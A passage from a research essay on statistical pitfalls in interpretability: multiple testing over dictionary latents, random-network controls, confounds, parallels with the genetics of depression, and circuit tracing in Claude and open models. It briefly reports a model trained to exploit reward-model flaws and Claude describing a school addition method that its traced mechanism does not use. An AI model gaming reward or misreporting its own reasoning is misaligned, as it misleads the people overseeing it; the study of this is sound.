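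The researchers tested 141 latents with 24 to 54 trials each. Of these, 17 count as interpretable if the language model must be right at least half the time, and 61 count if it only has to beat guessing at the 5% level. Luck would account for only about seven of those 61, so most of them have a detectable pattern, though often a faint one. The share of interpretable latents is therefore 12% or 43%, depending on the threshold. The researchers used the stricter threshold throughout and reported the other count in an appendix.

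The main question was whether stable latents, those that reappear with different random seeds, are more interpretable. An earlier comparison found no difference, but its latents were active so often that almost none were clearly interpretable. The researchers then tested less active latents, between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency, where a separate measure had already shown an advantage for stable latents. In this band, 53% of the stable latents passed the interpretability test, compared with 12% of all latents tested. The p-value for the difference between stable and unstable latents was 0.000008, but it doesn't account for the choice of band.

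On the separate measure, which used known biological annotations and no language model, the result varied with the band chosen. Within the chosen band, stable latents were 1.72 times as likely as latents in general to match a known concept. Across the whole range they were 1.47 times as likely, and in the most active fifth they were no more likely. The effect is probably real, but smaller for a whole dictionary than the headline result suggests. Jedryszek and Crook say they chose the band knowing where stability helps. They also report the earlier comparison, which readers need to make this adjustment.

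### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity appeared to track the task. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same check to neural networks by running a complete analysis on a system that can't contain the mechanism, to see whether the analysis still finds one. The researchers replaced all the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers, then looked for correlations between its activations on 300 film-review sentences and the reviews' sentiment. Some correlations passed the 5% threshold, but they were weak, and the researchers didn't expect them to survive a standard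 correction.

Their next result is harder to dismiss. They trained probes for sentiment on the real BERT and on 100 copies with random weights, and calculated

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{\text{number of random copies} + 1}$$

If three of the 100 copies did at least as well as the real model, the p-value would be 4/101, or about 4%. The real model's probes were far better than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better only at the middle layers. Much of the information is already in the words, and random layers pass it on. A probe that beats guessing therefore shows that the activations contain the information, but not that training put it there. Correcting for the number of tests would not reveal this, because the probes'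 success was not due to chance.

The random-network test works better for a claim about a layer or a method than for a search through a dictionary. With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 1%, and a Bonferroni threshold for a million latents would require about 20 million copies. A team can instead pool the latents from a few random networks. If 10% of the trained model's latents meet some criterion and 2% of the random networks' latents do, then perhaps a fifth of the trained model's latents that meet it are of a kind that appears without training.

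Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that the share of false discoveries can be large when latents are judged by a labelling score. They trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For each dictionary, a language model labelled 100 latents, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that gave each word a new random input every time it occurred scored close to chance, so the scoring method could detect a lack of structure.

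Heap and colleagues state several limits to this result. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models, which fits an earlier finding that labelling scores separated trained from random single-layer networks. In another study, dictionaries extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suspect that language differs because words and concepts are already rare and meaningful before any network processes them. Their dictionaries for random models also had simpler latents, which tended to be active on only one or a few distinct words. In trained models, latents became less tied to particular words in later layers. A latent for a single word is easy to label, so it can score well while revealing nothing about what the model learned. The researchers claim only that a high average score is not evidence that dictionaries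 capture what trained models learn, not that dictionaries fail to do so.

Another control leaves the model unchanged and randomises part of the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B whose directions had to stay close to random starting points. These dictionaries scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.69 on classifying concepts, compared with 0.72. The researchers attribute the second result partly to the number of latents. The classification test uses whichever of the 73,728 latents best separates the examples, and some will match a concept by chance.

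The random baseline still leaves considerable room for learning. Each direction only has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the dictionaries explained 58% of the variation in activations instead of 85%, and were worse at changing one fact about a city without disturbing others. Training therefore improves dictionaries, but the improvement barely shows in the usual scores for labels and classification.

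*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from these demands because its purpose is to generate hypotheses. That is sensible when following up each lead takes little work. A team can reasonably read 20 transcripts to find one fault, but checking 626 latents for each relevant one would take too much work.

### Chance or confounds

Researchers can generate more prompts for a language model much more easily than they can scan more brains. Suppose a latent's average activation differs between flattering and fair replies by half a standard deviation. An 80% chance of detecting this difference requires about 63 replies of each kind when testing one latent at the 5% threshold, and about 317 at the Bonferroni threshold for a million latents. Testing a million times as many latents therefore takes only about five times as many replies, so researchers can limit false positives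 and still detect effects of this size.

Adding more replies does not remove a confound, which is a difference between the two sets other than the one under study. If the flattering replies are longer, all latents that track length will differ between the sets. Their p-values will shrink as the team adds replies, and they would pass every round of retesting in the table above. Differences in topic, politeness and formatting cause the same problem, and a large dictionary probably has latents for all of them.

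In the Boltz-1 study, for example, Jedryszek and Crook wrote a simple rule that picked the intruder using only the amino acids that activated the latent. Over 5,640 trials, the rule was right 36.3% of the time, compared with 34.3% for the language model. Of the 17 latents that had passed, 16 also passed when judged by the rule. When the intruder had the same most common amino acid as the other stretches, the language model's accuracy fell to 15.3%, no better than guessing. The 17 passes were very unlikely to be luck, since each had at most a one in a thousand chance of happening that way. But the test had mostly measured whether a latent responds to one kind of amino acid, which is little evidence of its biological function.

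Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, designed their study to avoid a similar problem. They used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to select latents for each task, such as completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and analysed prompts in groups with the same task, answer and length. When the groups were pooled, differences between them accounted for most of a typical probe's weight, so the probe was mostly a contrast between answers and lengths. They could not have found this with the correction alone. Finding out whether changing a selected latent alters the model's output also takes more than the correction, because it requires an intervention.

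The evidence therefore suggests that confounds are the larger problem when prompts are plentiful, but sometimes prompts are scarce. Suppose a latent is active on 1% of replies that contain a fault and never on others. To pass the Bonferroni threshold for a million latents, it must be active on at least 26 faulty replies, so a team would need about 2,600 faulty replies in total. Few teams have 2,600 examples of a model deceiving someone. Interventions are also hard to repeat on many prompts, since ablating a million latents one at a time on just 100 prompts takes 100 million runs. Chance matters most when examples or runs are limited in this way, as they are for many of the faults that worry safety researchers.

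Matched pairs remove only the confounds that a team has thought of. A team that doesn't suspect that reply length is a confound won't match for it, so open-ended search still relies on people to think of other explanations for a result.

### The tests that targeted teams don't count

A targeted team starts with better odds, because its hypotheses are more likely to be true than a random latent is to be relevant. Suppose a field tests 100 hypotheses, half of them true, with the same 80% detection rate and 5% threshold. It would confirm 40 true hypotheses and two or three false ones, so about 94% of its findings would be right.

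That figure assumes one test per hypothesis. If each team tries 12 layers and reports the best, a false hypothesis passes 46% of the time when the tests are independent. The field then confirms almost all 50 true hypotheses but also 23 false ones, so about 68% of its findings are right. Results from neighbouring layers are usually correlated, so fewer false hypotheses would pass in practice. But teams also choose between prompt wordings, token positions and measures. Four wordings, 12 layers, three positions and two measures make 288 combinations, and a false hypothesis would pass about 14 of them by chance.

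One advantage of a dictionary search is that anyone can look up how many latents it tested. The number of layers and wordings that a targeted team tried may be recorded only in its notes, and readers can't correct for tests they don't know about. Psychology responded to its own crisis over false findings partly with preregistration, a public version of the advance predictions described earlier. A targeted team could also log every combination it tries and use the log to correct the threshold, or choose the layer and wording on half of its prompts and run one final test on the rest.

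Checking results before all the data are in also adds tests. If a team adds prompts in five equal batches, tests after each, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, a false hypothesis passes about 14% of the time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this for patching and ablation experiments. Its method calculates a range for the size of an effect and updates it as results arrive. The stated confidence holds at every point, so a team can stop whenever it likes. Such ranges usually take more runs than a single test of fixed size, but a version that adapts to how much the results vary cut the runs needed for certification by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments. Those experiments, on networks that classify handwritten digits and the indirect-object circuits in GPT-2 small, also showed that some apparent differences between methods had no statistical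 support. A search through a dictionary would also need a correction for the number of latents, since ranges that are reliable for one latent can still mislead when a team checks a million.

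## What genetics learned from testing chosen genes and then the whole genome

Geneticists looking for the causes of common diseases faced the same choice between testing likely genes and searching the whole genome. They started with likely genes because they could not yet search the whole genome, and most of their findings about depression turned out to be wrong. Twin studies put the heritability of depression at about 37%, so there were real genetic effects to find.

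### How a candidate-gene study works

Geneticists call a place in the DNA where people differ a variant. In a candidate-gene study, researchers pick a gene whose biological role suggests a link to a disease, pick a variant in it, and compare how common each version of the variant is in patients and in healthy people. Suppose one version makes up 46% of the copies in patients and 43% in healthy people. The odds of finding it are 0.46/0.54, or 0.85, in patients and 0.43/0.57, or 0.75, in healthy people. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.13. A ratio of 1 would mean that the variant has no association with the disease.

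The most popular candidate gene for depression was the one for the serotonin transporter, a protein that moves the brain chemical serotonin into cells. It seemed a sensible choice because many researchers believed that serotonin played a part in depression, and because the gene has a short and a long version, both common and easy to tell apart. Researchers could also afford to read one variant, but not yet hundreds of thousands. In 2003, Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more strongly linked to depression in people with the short version. Their paper had more than 8,000 citations by 2018.

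*The Genetics of Major Depression* (Flint and Kendler, 2014) reports that by 2013, a search for articles on genetic association and depression returned more than 1,500 hits, and researchers had tested almost 200 genes. Few groups agreed. Flint and Kendler collected meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, for 26 of the genes. Seven genes had a significant result at the 5% level in at least one meta-analysis, whereas chance alone would produce one or two among 26 single tests.

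But several genes had more than one meta-analysis, and these often disagreed. For *MTHFR*, three of six were significant. The largest of the six, with 3,341 patients and 13,840 other people, found an odds ratio of 1.016, which is almost no effect. The significant results had an average odds ratio of 1.35. The largest whole-genome study at that time had about a 90% chance of detecting a common variant with an odds ratio of 1.2 or more, but it had detected none of the candidates. Flint and Kendler concluded that no candidate gene had much convincing support, though some might have real effects much smaller than anyone had claimed.

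### Eighteen popular genes in very large samples

In 2019, Border, Keller and colleagues retested the 18 most popular candidate genes for depression, those that at least ten articles on depression had studied between 1991 and 2016. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019) calls this the largest and most comprehensive study of these genes. The researchers registered their main analyses in advance. Their data covered 621,214 people, and individual analyses used between 62,138 and 443,264. They used eight measures of depression, such as diagnosis, current severity and number of episodes, and five measures of adversity, such as childhood abuse and poverty.

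Sixteen of the genes had one variant that dominated the earlier literature. For these variants, the researchers set the significance threshold at 0.05/16, which is lenient because they tested each variant about 40 times.

| What the researchers tested | What passed |
|---|---|
| The effect of each of the 16 variants on depression | One variant, on one measure |
| Whether adversity changes a variant's effect | Nothing |
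| Each of the 18 genes as a whole | One gene, *DRD2*, in one of the two datasets |
| The 18 genes as a set, compared with all other genes | No stronger association than for other genes |
| For comparison, the 16 strongest variants from a search of the whole genome | Three variants |

The variant that passed lowered the score for current severity by about 1.7% per copy. Detecting an effect that small takes more than 100,000 people.

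Defenders of candidate genes had argued that very large studies measure depression too crudely. To test this, the researchers simulated data in which a coin toss decided half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma. Even then, they would almost certainly have detected any effect that a study of 1,000 people had a 50% chance of finding. In the real data, childhood trauma clearly raised the odds of depression by about two thirds, so the measurements were good enough to detect a known cause.

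The last row of the table shows that even variants with better support often fail a second test. These variants have such small effects that the researchers expected only two to seven of the 16 to pass. The candidates' failure therefore rules out effects as large as the earlier studies reported, but not tiny ones.

### Why so many findings were wrong

One cause was that the studies were too small to reliably detect the effects they tested for. *A Critical Review of the First 10 Years of Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction* covers 103 psychiatric studies from 2000 to 2009 that tested whether a chosen gene changes the effect of a chosen experience. Their median sample was 345 people. A study of that size has less than a 10% chance of detecting an effect that geneticists would consider moderate.

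Small studies miss true effects, and they also make a larger share of the reported findings false. If $\pi$ is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, $P$ the chance of detecting a true one, and $\alpha$ the significance threshold, then

$$\text{share of findings that are false} = \frac{\alpha(1-\pi)}{\alpha(1-\pi) + P\pi}$$

If 5% of the hypotheses are true and studies detect 55% of the true ones, 63% of the findings at the usual significance threshold of 0.05 are false. If 1% are true and studies detect 10% of them, which may be more realistic according to the review, 98% of the findings are false. An earlier estimate that 95% of candidate-gene findings were false implies that between 0.3% and 3% of the hypotheses were true. Researchers had good biological reasons for their guesses, but they didn't understand depression well enough for those reasons to help much.

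Selective publication hid the problem. Of 47 new findings in the review, 45 were significant, but only 10 of 37 attempts to replicate a finding succeeded. If the effects were real, larger replications should have succeeded more often, but the successful ones had a median of 154 people and the failed ones 377. The most likely explanation is that small studies were published mainly when their results were positive. *Replication validity of genetic association studies* (2001) pooled 370 studies of 36 associations with various diseases and traits, and found that the first study often suggested a stronger effect than later research did.

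Flexible analysis made positive results easy to get. In *I Just Ran a Thousand Analyses*, Heininga, Oldehinkel and colleagues (2015) tested Caspi's idea on one group of Dutch adolescents in every way their data allowed. They had nine measures of depression, ten of childhood adversity, eight terms for representing the gene, and three samples (boys, girls and both together). Of the resulting 2,160 tests, about 170 (7.9%) were significant, and a team that reported only one of these would appear to have confirmed the idea. Chance would produce about 108. The excess may not mean much, because the tests reuse the same people and so are not independent. Heininga and colleagues concluded that chance was at least as plausible as real differences between studies as an explanation for the conflicting literature.

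Geneticists had known about these flaws for years, Keller said, but researchers in other fields, including psychology, kept publishing small candidate studies. *A Systematic Review of Candidate Genes for Major Depression* (Norkeviciene, Gocentiene and colleagues, 2022) covered 141 such studies from 2012 to 2019. They reported significant results for 172 variants, but results from two or more studies agreed for only 13 of them. About 69% of the studies didn't report calculating whether their sample was large enough. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (Chmiel and Kopańska, 2026) still found mixed and poorly replicated results on whether candidate genes change the benefits of exercise.

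### The candidates that held up

Some candidate genes were associated with disease. *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (2002) counted 166 disease associations that researchers had studied at least three times, and six of them replicated consistently. Well over half of the other 160 had replicated at least once, so a single replication was weak evidence.

Two of the best-supported examples are a variant in the insulin gene, which affects the risk of type 1 diabetes, and a variant in the gene *PPARG*, which affects the risk of type 2. Both pass even the strict threshold for searches of the whole genome. The insulin gene was a much better guess for type 1 diabetes than any gene was for depression, because type 1 diabetes is a failure to make enough insulin.

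Genes chosen on the basis of a detailed biological argument can still show no association with a disorder. Wong, Arathimos and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders*, studied a brain signalling system that affects behaviour resembling depression and anxiety in rodents. They used software to pick variants likely to affect how the relevant genes work, added three from an earlier study, and tested all 15 in samples of 85,881 to 386,769 people. None was associated with depression or anxiety after correction for the number of tests. Three other variants, which an earlier search of the whole genome had linked to depression, were associated with it again, so the data and analysis could detect real associations. The result shows only that these inherited differences in the signalling system don't detectably change a person's risk,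 and the system may still be relevant to depression.

### Scanning the whole genome

In a genome-wide association study, researchers make the same comparison between patients and others, but for variants across all the DNA. The human genome has about 11 million places where a single letter commonly differs between people. Neighbouring variants are usually inherited together, so a few hundred thousand well-chosen ones can stand in for most of the rest. In a simulation that Flint and Kendler cite, a set of about 400,000 gave an 82% chance of detecting a variant with an odds ratio of 1.2, compared with 88% for a far denser set.

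This overlap between neighbours also explains the usual threshold of $5 \times 10^{-8}$, which Risch and Merikangas proposed as the Bonferroni correction for a million independent tests. As with a million latents, the correction requires only about five times as much data as a single test at the 5% threshold. For a version that makes up 15% of gene copies and has an odds ratio of 1.25, an 80% chance of detection requires about 1,200 patients and 1,200 controls at the 5% threshold, and nearly 6,000 of each at the genome-wide threshold.

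Researchers then retest the variants that pass, using a separate group of people. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) showed that such replication raises the probability that a finding is true, and retesting a list of latents has a similar effect.

Whole-genome scans did not help with depression until the samples grew. Flint and Kendler reviewed nine scans, the largest with 9,240 patients, and found no robust result. A scan that began with 353 patients had reported a variant, but no other scan detected it, and Flint and Kendler considered it a likely false positive. A later analysis of 135,458 patients and 344,901 other people found 44 locations linked to depression. Kamran, Bibi and colleagues (2022) report in *Major Depressive Disorder* that large studies had found hundreds by 2022.

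These findings are reliable, but each has a small effect. The strongest signal in the analysis that found 44 locations had an odds ratio of 1.044, and detecting it even at the 5% threshold would take about 34,100 people. Flint and Kendler describe estimates that thousands of variants contribute to the risk of depression.

Finding a location in the genome also doesn't explain how it affects a disease. The variant that passes the test may only be near the one that has the effect. For instance, researchers linked autoimmune disease to a variant that changes the protein made by a gene called *CTLA4*, but it turned out to be a stand-in for a nearby variant that probably affects how the gene is regulated. *A Critical Review of the First 10 Years of Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction* cites a count of 531 of the most robust variants from genome-wide studies of many conditions. Only 11% were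 in exons, the parts of genes that mostly code for proteins, where researchers had usually looked for candidates. Another 45% were in non-coding stretches inside genes and 43% were between genes, where it is harder to tell what a variant does. Kamran and colleagues wrote that, despite the hundreds of locations found, nobody yet understood how depression develops.

### Parallels with model internals

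Enkhbayar mentions genomics only in passing in his study of knockoffs, but the two fields are similar enough for a closer comparison.

Both depend on the quality of researchers' guesses. Interpretability researchers probably guess well about which concepts a language model represents, since probes for ordinary concepts often succeed. They may be worse at guessing which component or direction produces a behaviour, and nobody seems to have measured how often they are right. The diabetes genes suggest that guesses are most useful where people already understand much of the system. Choosing the indirect object in a sentence is such a case, because a person can write down an algorithm for it. Emergent misalignment, in which training on bad car advice made a model suggest bank robbery, was more like depression, in that researchers understood little about it when they first saw it.

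Researchers in both fields also run far more tests than any single paper reveals. Heininga's 2,160 analyses of one idea in genetics are like trying many layers, prompt wordings and measures in interpretability. Genome-wide researchers ran far more tests than candidate-gene researchers, but their findings were more reliable because their threshold accounted for all of the tests. This suggests that in interpretability, a search of a million latents with a suitable correction can be more trustworthy than a targeted study that tries 288 combinations and reports one.

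However, this precedent supports open-ended search less strongly than it may seem to. Scanning the whole genome revealed little about depression while samples were small, and it produced a probable false positive. Border, Keller and colleagues, and later Wong and colleagues, tested chosen genes in large samples and got clear, though negative, answers. Larger samples, appropriate significance thresholds and replication improved both approaches. Only the scans, though, found locations that nobody would have chosen to test.

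Replication needs a clearer meaning in interpretability. In genetics, it means finding the same association between a variant and a trait in new people. For a latent, it could mean responding consistently on new prompts, or reappearing in a dictionary trained with another random seed or in another model. Consistent responses on new prompts don't show that a second dictionary would contain the latent or that other models work the same way.

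### Where the comparison breaks down

A genome has a fixed list of variants, so two teams can test the same one and pool their data, as the meta-analyses did. But teams that use different dictionaries may have no latents in common, because a dictionary's latents depend on its size, training text and seed. They can avoid this by using the same public dictionary, or by searching neurons or attention heads, which are the same for everyone who studies the model.

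The fixed list also makes a search that finds nothing more informative. Geneticists know roughly how much common variation their tests cover, so Flint and Kendler could conclude that common variants with large effects on depression were unlikely to exist. Nobody can yet calculate what share of a model's concepts a dictionary covers, so a team that finds no latent for deception can't draw a similar conclusion.

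Interpretability researchers can ablate a latent or patch an activation and see the result within seconds. Geneticists can't change a gene in thousands of people to see who becomes depressed, so they compare inherited differences instead. Direct experiments should make it faster to get from a location in a model to a mechanism, a step that has held up genetics. They don't remove the problem of stand-ins, because a patch can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

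Except on rare faults, data are also far easier to get than in genetics, so small samples are harder to excuse. But a thousand replies from one chatbot are more like a thousand measurements of one person than measurements of a thousand people. They can show with great confidence how that chatbot works and still reveal little about other models. For example, Ferrando and colleagues found weaker steering effects for known and unknown entities in two larger models than in Gemma 2 2B. For a claim about language models in general, the relevant sample size is the number of models tested, which is often below ten.

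## Confirming a candidate mechanism: circuit tracing followed by intervention

When a latent is linked to a behaviour, its label doesn't show how it affects other latents or the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a two-stage method that Anthropic researchers use to find these effects. First, they compute an attribution graph, which shows which latents influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Then they change some of those latents in the real model and check whether the effects match the graph.

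### Building an attribution graph

An SAE is awkward for circuit tracing because it describes activations at only one point in the model. Tracing how a latent at layer 5 affects one at layer 9 requires following the effect through the MLPs in between, and an MLP's response to one input depends on its other inputs. A transcoder avoids this problem by approximating the MLP itself with a few active latents.

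Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \leq \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$, and $a^{\ell'}$ holds the latent activations at layer $\ell'$. Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen latents, while the cross-layer transcoder used only latents in layer 1. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other across layers. If the real model works that way, the shorter graph is easier to read but less accurate.

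Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model and a transcoder with 10 million latents, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, all of which the original got right with less than 80% confidence. That is too unreliable for a stand-in, so the researchers build a local version for each prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder missed, as fixed error terms, and copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The local version then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. These corrections guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

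With attention fixed, the effect of one latent on another is a simple product. If $a_s$ is the activation of the source latent and $w_{s \to t}$ the weight connecting it to the target, the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a latent for saying "Austin" might receive inputs of 2 from a Texas latent, 1.5 from a latent for capitals and −0.5 from an error term. These invented numbers add up to 3, so the latent is active if its threshold is below 3.

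Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The researchers therefore estimate each latent's influence on the output along all paths, and by default keep the latents that together account for about 80% of the total. This leaves about one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges, but that is often still hundreds of nodes. They then group latents by hand into supernodes. In a graph for completing the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", three latents responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers grouped them.

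### The rhyming couplet

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. When asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. They traced the graph back from "rabbit" and found that an important part of it was on the newline token between the two lines. There, latents for the sound of "grab it" activated latents for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then hypothesized that the model picks candidate rhymes before writing the line, then writes towards one of them.

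If the "rabbit" latents act as a plan, suppressing them should change the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line that led to "habit". They also tried suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while raising a "green" latent taken from another poem, at each token in turn. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline.

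They then inserted the "rabbit" or "green" latents into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model originally wrote a line ending in "night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The new line makes sense but doesn't rhyme, so the model fit the sentence to the inserted word even though that broke the rhyme.

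This is good evidence that what the model represents at the newline can determine the whole line, but weaker evidence that the model usually plans this way. The researchers found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the transcoder lacked the right latents or because the model doesn't always plan. One of their published "rabbit" examples also ends in "hare", which fits a latent for the animal better than a plan to use a particular word.

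### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph had two main routes. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out the last digit through a "lookup table" latent that was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and favoured answers ending in 5. Together, the two routes gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1.

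To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of latents to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit route, left the estimate of size mostly intact, and changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The experiment therefore supports two separate routes but not this explanation of the new last digit, and the researchers warned against reading much into it.

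A better test used a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, on which the lookup latent was also active. Volume 1 would have appeared in 1960, so the model has to add 36 to 1959 to get the year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this latent with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. They had identified the latent on plain sums, so the way they found it did not guarantee that it would play a role in a citation.

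Addition is an unusually easy case because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each latent is active. Even so, they made mistakes when they labelled latents from ordinary text, such as taking the lookup latent for one that represents a sum ending in 5. Labels for latents about refusal or deception, where nobody can list every case, are probably less accurate.

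### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Error terms are one reason. In a representative graph, for a sentence ending in "telephone", 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt and the rest to error terms, which nobody can interpret. In another case, the researchers gave Claude a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

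Circuit tracing also holds attention patterns fixed, so its graphs don't show why the model attends to a particular token. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction, but not that the model attended to it because it came after "Aunt", a step that earlier work on attention heads had already explained. Similarly, on multiple-choice questions, the graph shows the model copying the letter B but not how it recognised B as the right answer.

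Graphs also omit inactive latents by default, though a latent's inactivity can explain the model's behavior. Claude has latents for being unable to answer, and latents for well-known names suppress them. The researchers discovered this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin", so they needed this targeted contrast to complete an open-ended analysis.

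Grouping latents depends on judgment. Ameisen and colleagues tried several ways to automate it, but none covered all the groupings they needed. They didn't measure whether their groups were sensible, and left readers to decide. Grouping is hard to avoid, though. For example, across twelve prompts that Claude completed with "during", no latent was active on all twelve. Lindsey and colleagues reduced the risk of bias by choosing labels and groups before measuring any interventions. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also relies on human experts to derive the final circuit, while *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce the manual work.

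### How an intervention can succeed too easily

Some of the interventions were almost certain to succeed. Suppose latent A feeds latent B, B feeds C, and C raises the score of a word. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues change A, hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer, and keep the attention patterns fixed. The drop in B then follows almost entirely from the arithmetic that produced the graph, so only the effects on C and the word test the hypothesis. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends circuit tracing to an image generator, tests its graphs by ablating latents in the original model, because experiments inside the local replacement model always agree with the graph.

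Researchers also have freedom in choosing how to intervene. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push latents to negative multiples of their normal values, because setting them to zero changed too little. They usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Their explanation, that a group of latents probably captures only part of a mechanism, is reasonable. But strong pushes and a free choice of layer both make a false hypothesis easier to confirm.

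A broader check doesn't depend on such choices for each case. On 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every latent in the graph and compared the effects on later latents with the influence calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also made matching changes to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the changes in activations pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a short chain of latents deserves more trust than a long one.

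The paper is made up of successes, so clear refutations are hard to find. The answer of 91 is a small one. A more instructive case involves a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models (which score replies during training), such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best soup ingredient, the model said "Chocolate". In the graph, latents for the reward models' flaws contributed only weakly, and general cooking latents contributed more. Yet suppressing the latents for the flaws changed the answer to "vegetables". A weak path in a graph can therefore still decide the output, possibly in this case because "Chocolate" was only slightly ahead.

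### Repeating the tests on open models

Outsiders can't run these experiments on Claude. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces attribution graphs for open-weight models. The website Neuronpedia hosts the graphs, along with replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) traced couplets that open models had completed with a rhyme. They found an interpretable rhyming circuit in the larger models, but little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, latents for that position made the model attend back to the end of the first line, and rhyming latents then stayed active until the model wrote a rhyming word. This is closer to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues first expected than to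 the planning they found in Claude. Ameisen worked on both studies, so a difference in method between rival groups is an unlikely explanation.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It steered the models with the difference between average activations, which requires no transcoder. The interventions changed planning in both directions (roughly, choosing a target word and choosing the words that lead up to it), though results differed somewhat between models. Lindsey and colleagues had argued that forming a hypothesis is often the hardest step, and that simpler tools may be enough to test it afterwards. Here, a graph led to the idea that the model plans its rhymes, and a simple targeted method tested the idea on many more models.

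*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tests the planning site on open models with open transcoders. Reviewers of an earlier version pointed out a structural bias in its sweep over token positions and asked whether another experiment was large enough to detect an effect. Calculating the answer to that question led to a rerun, which revealed an additional mechanism that the original experiment had missed. A test that is too small can miss part of a mechanism even when researchers know where to look.

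### Whether a discovery score predicts an effect

An edge in an attribution graph estimates an effect, whereas most searches through a dictionary rank latents by how closely their activation correlates with a behaviour. Guo and colleagues tested whether these correlation scores predict the effect of changing a latent.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A method that scores each latent's importance for predicting the answer selected 39 latents. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations only a quarter as much. The researchers chose the example afterwards as an illustration, but they also prove that there is no general reason to expect the ranking by importance score to match the ranking by ablation effect.

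The proof uses the fact that natural prompts vary a model's activations only in some directions. Let $F(x)$ be the model's output for activation $x$, let $x_0$ be any activation that occurs naturally, and let $\zeta$ be a direction at right angles to every difference between natural activations. Then

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_0)$$

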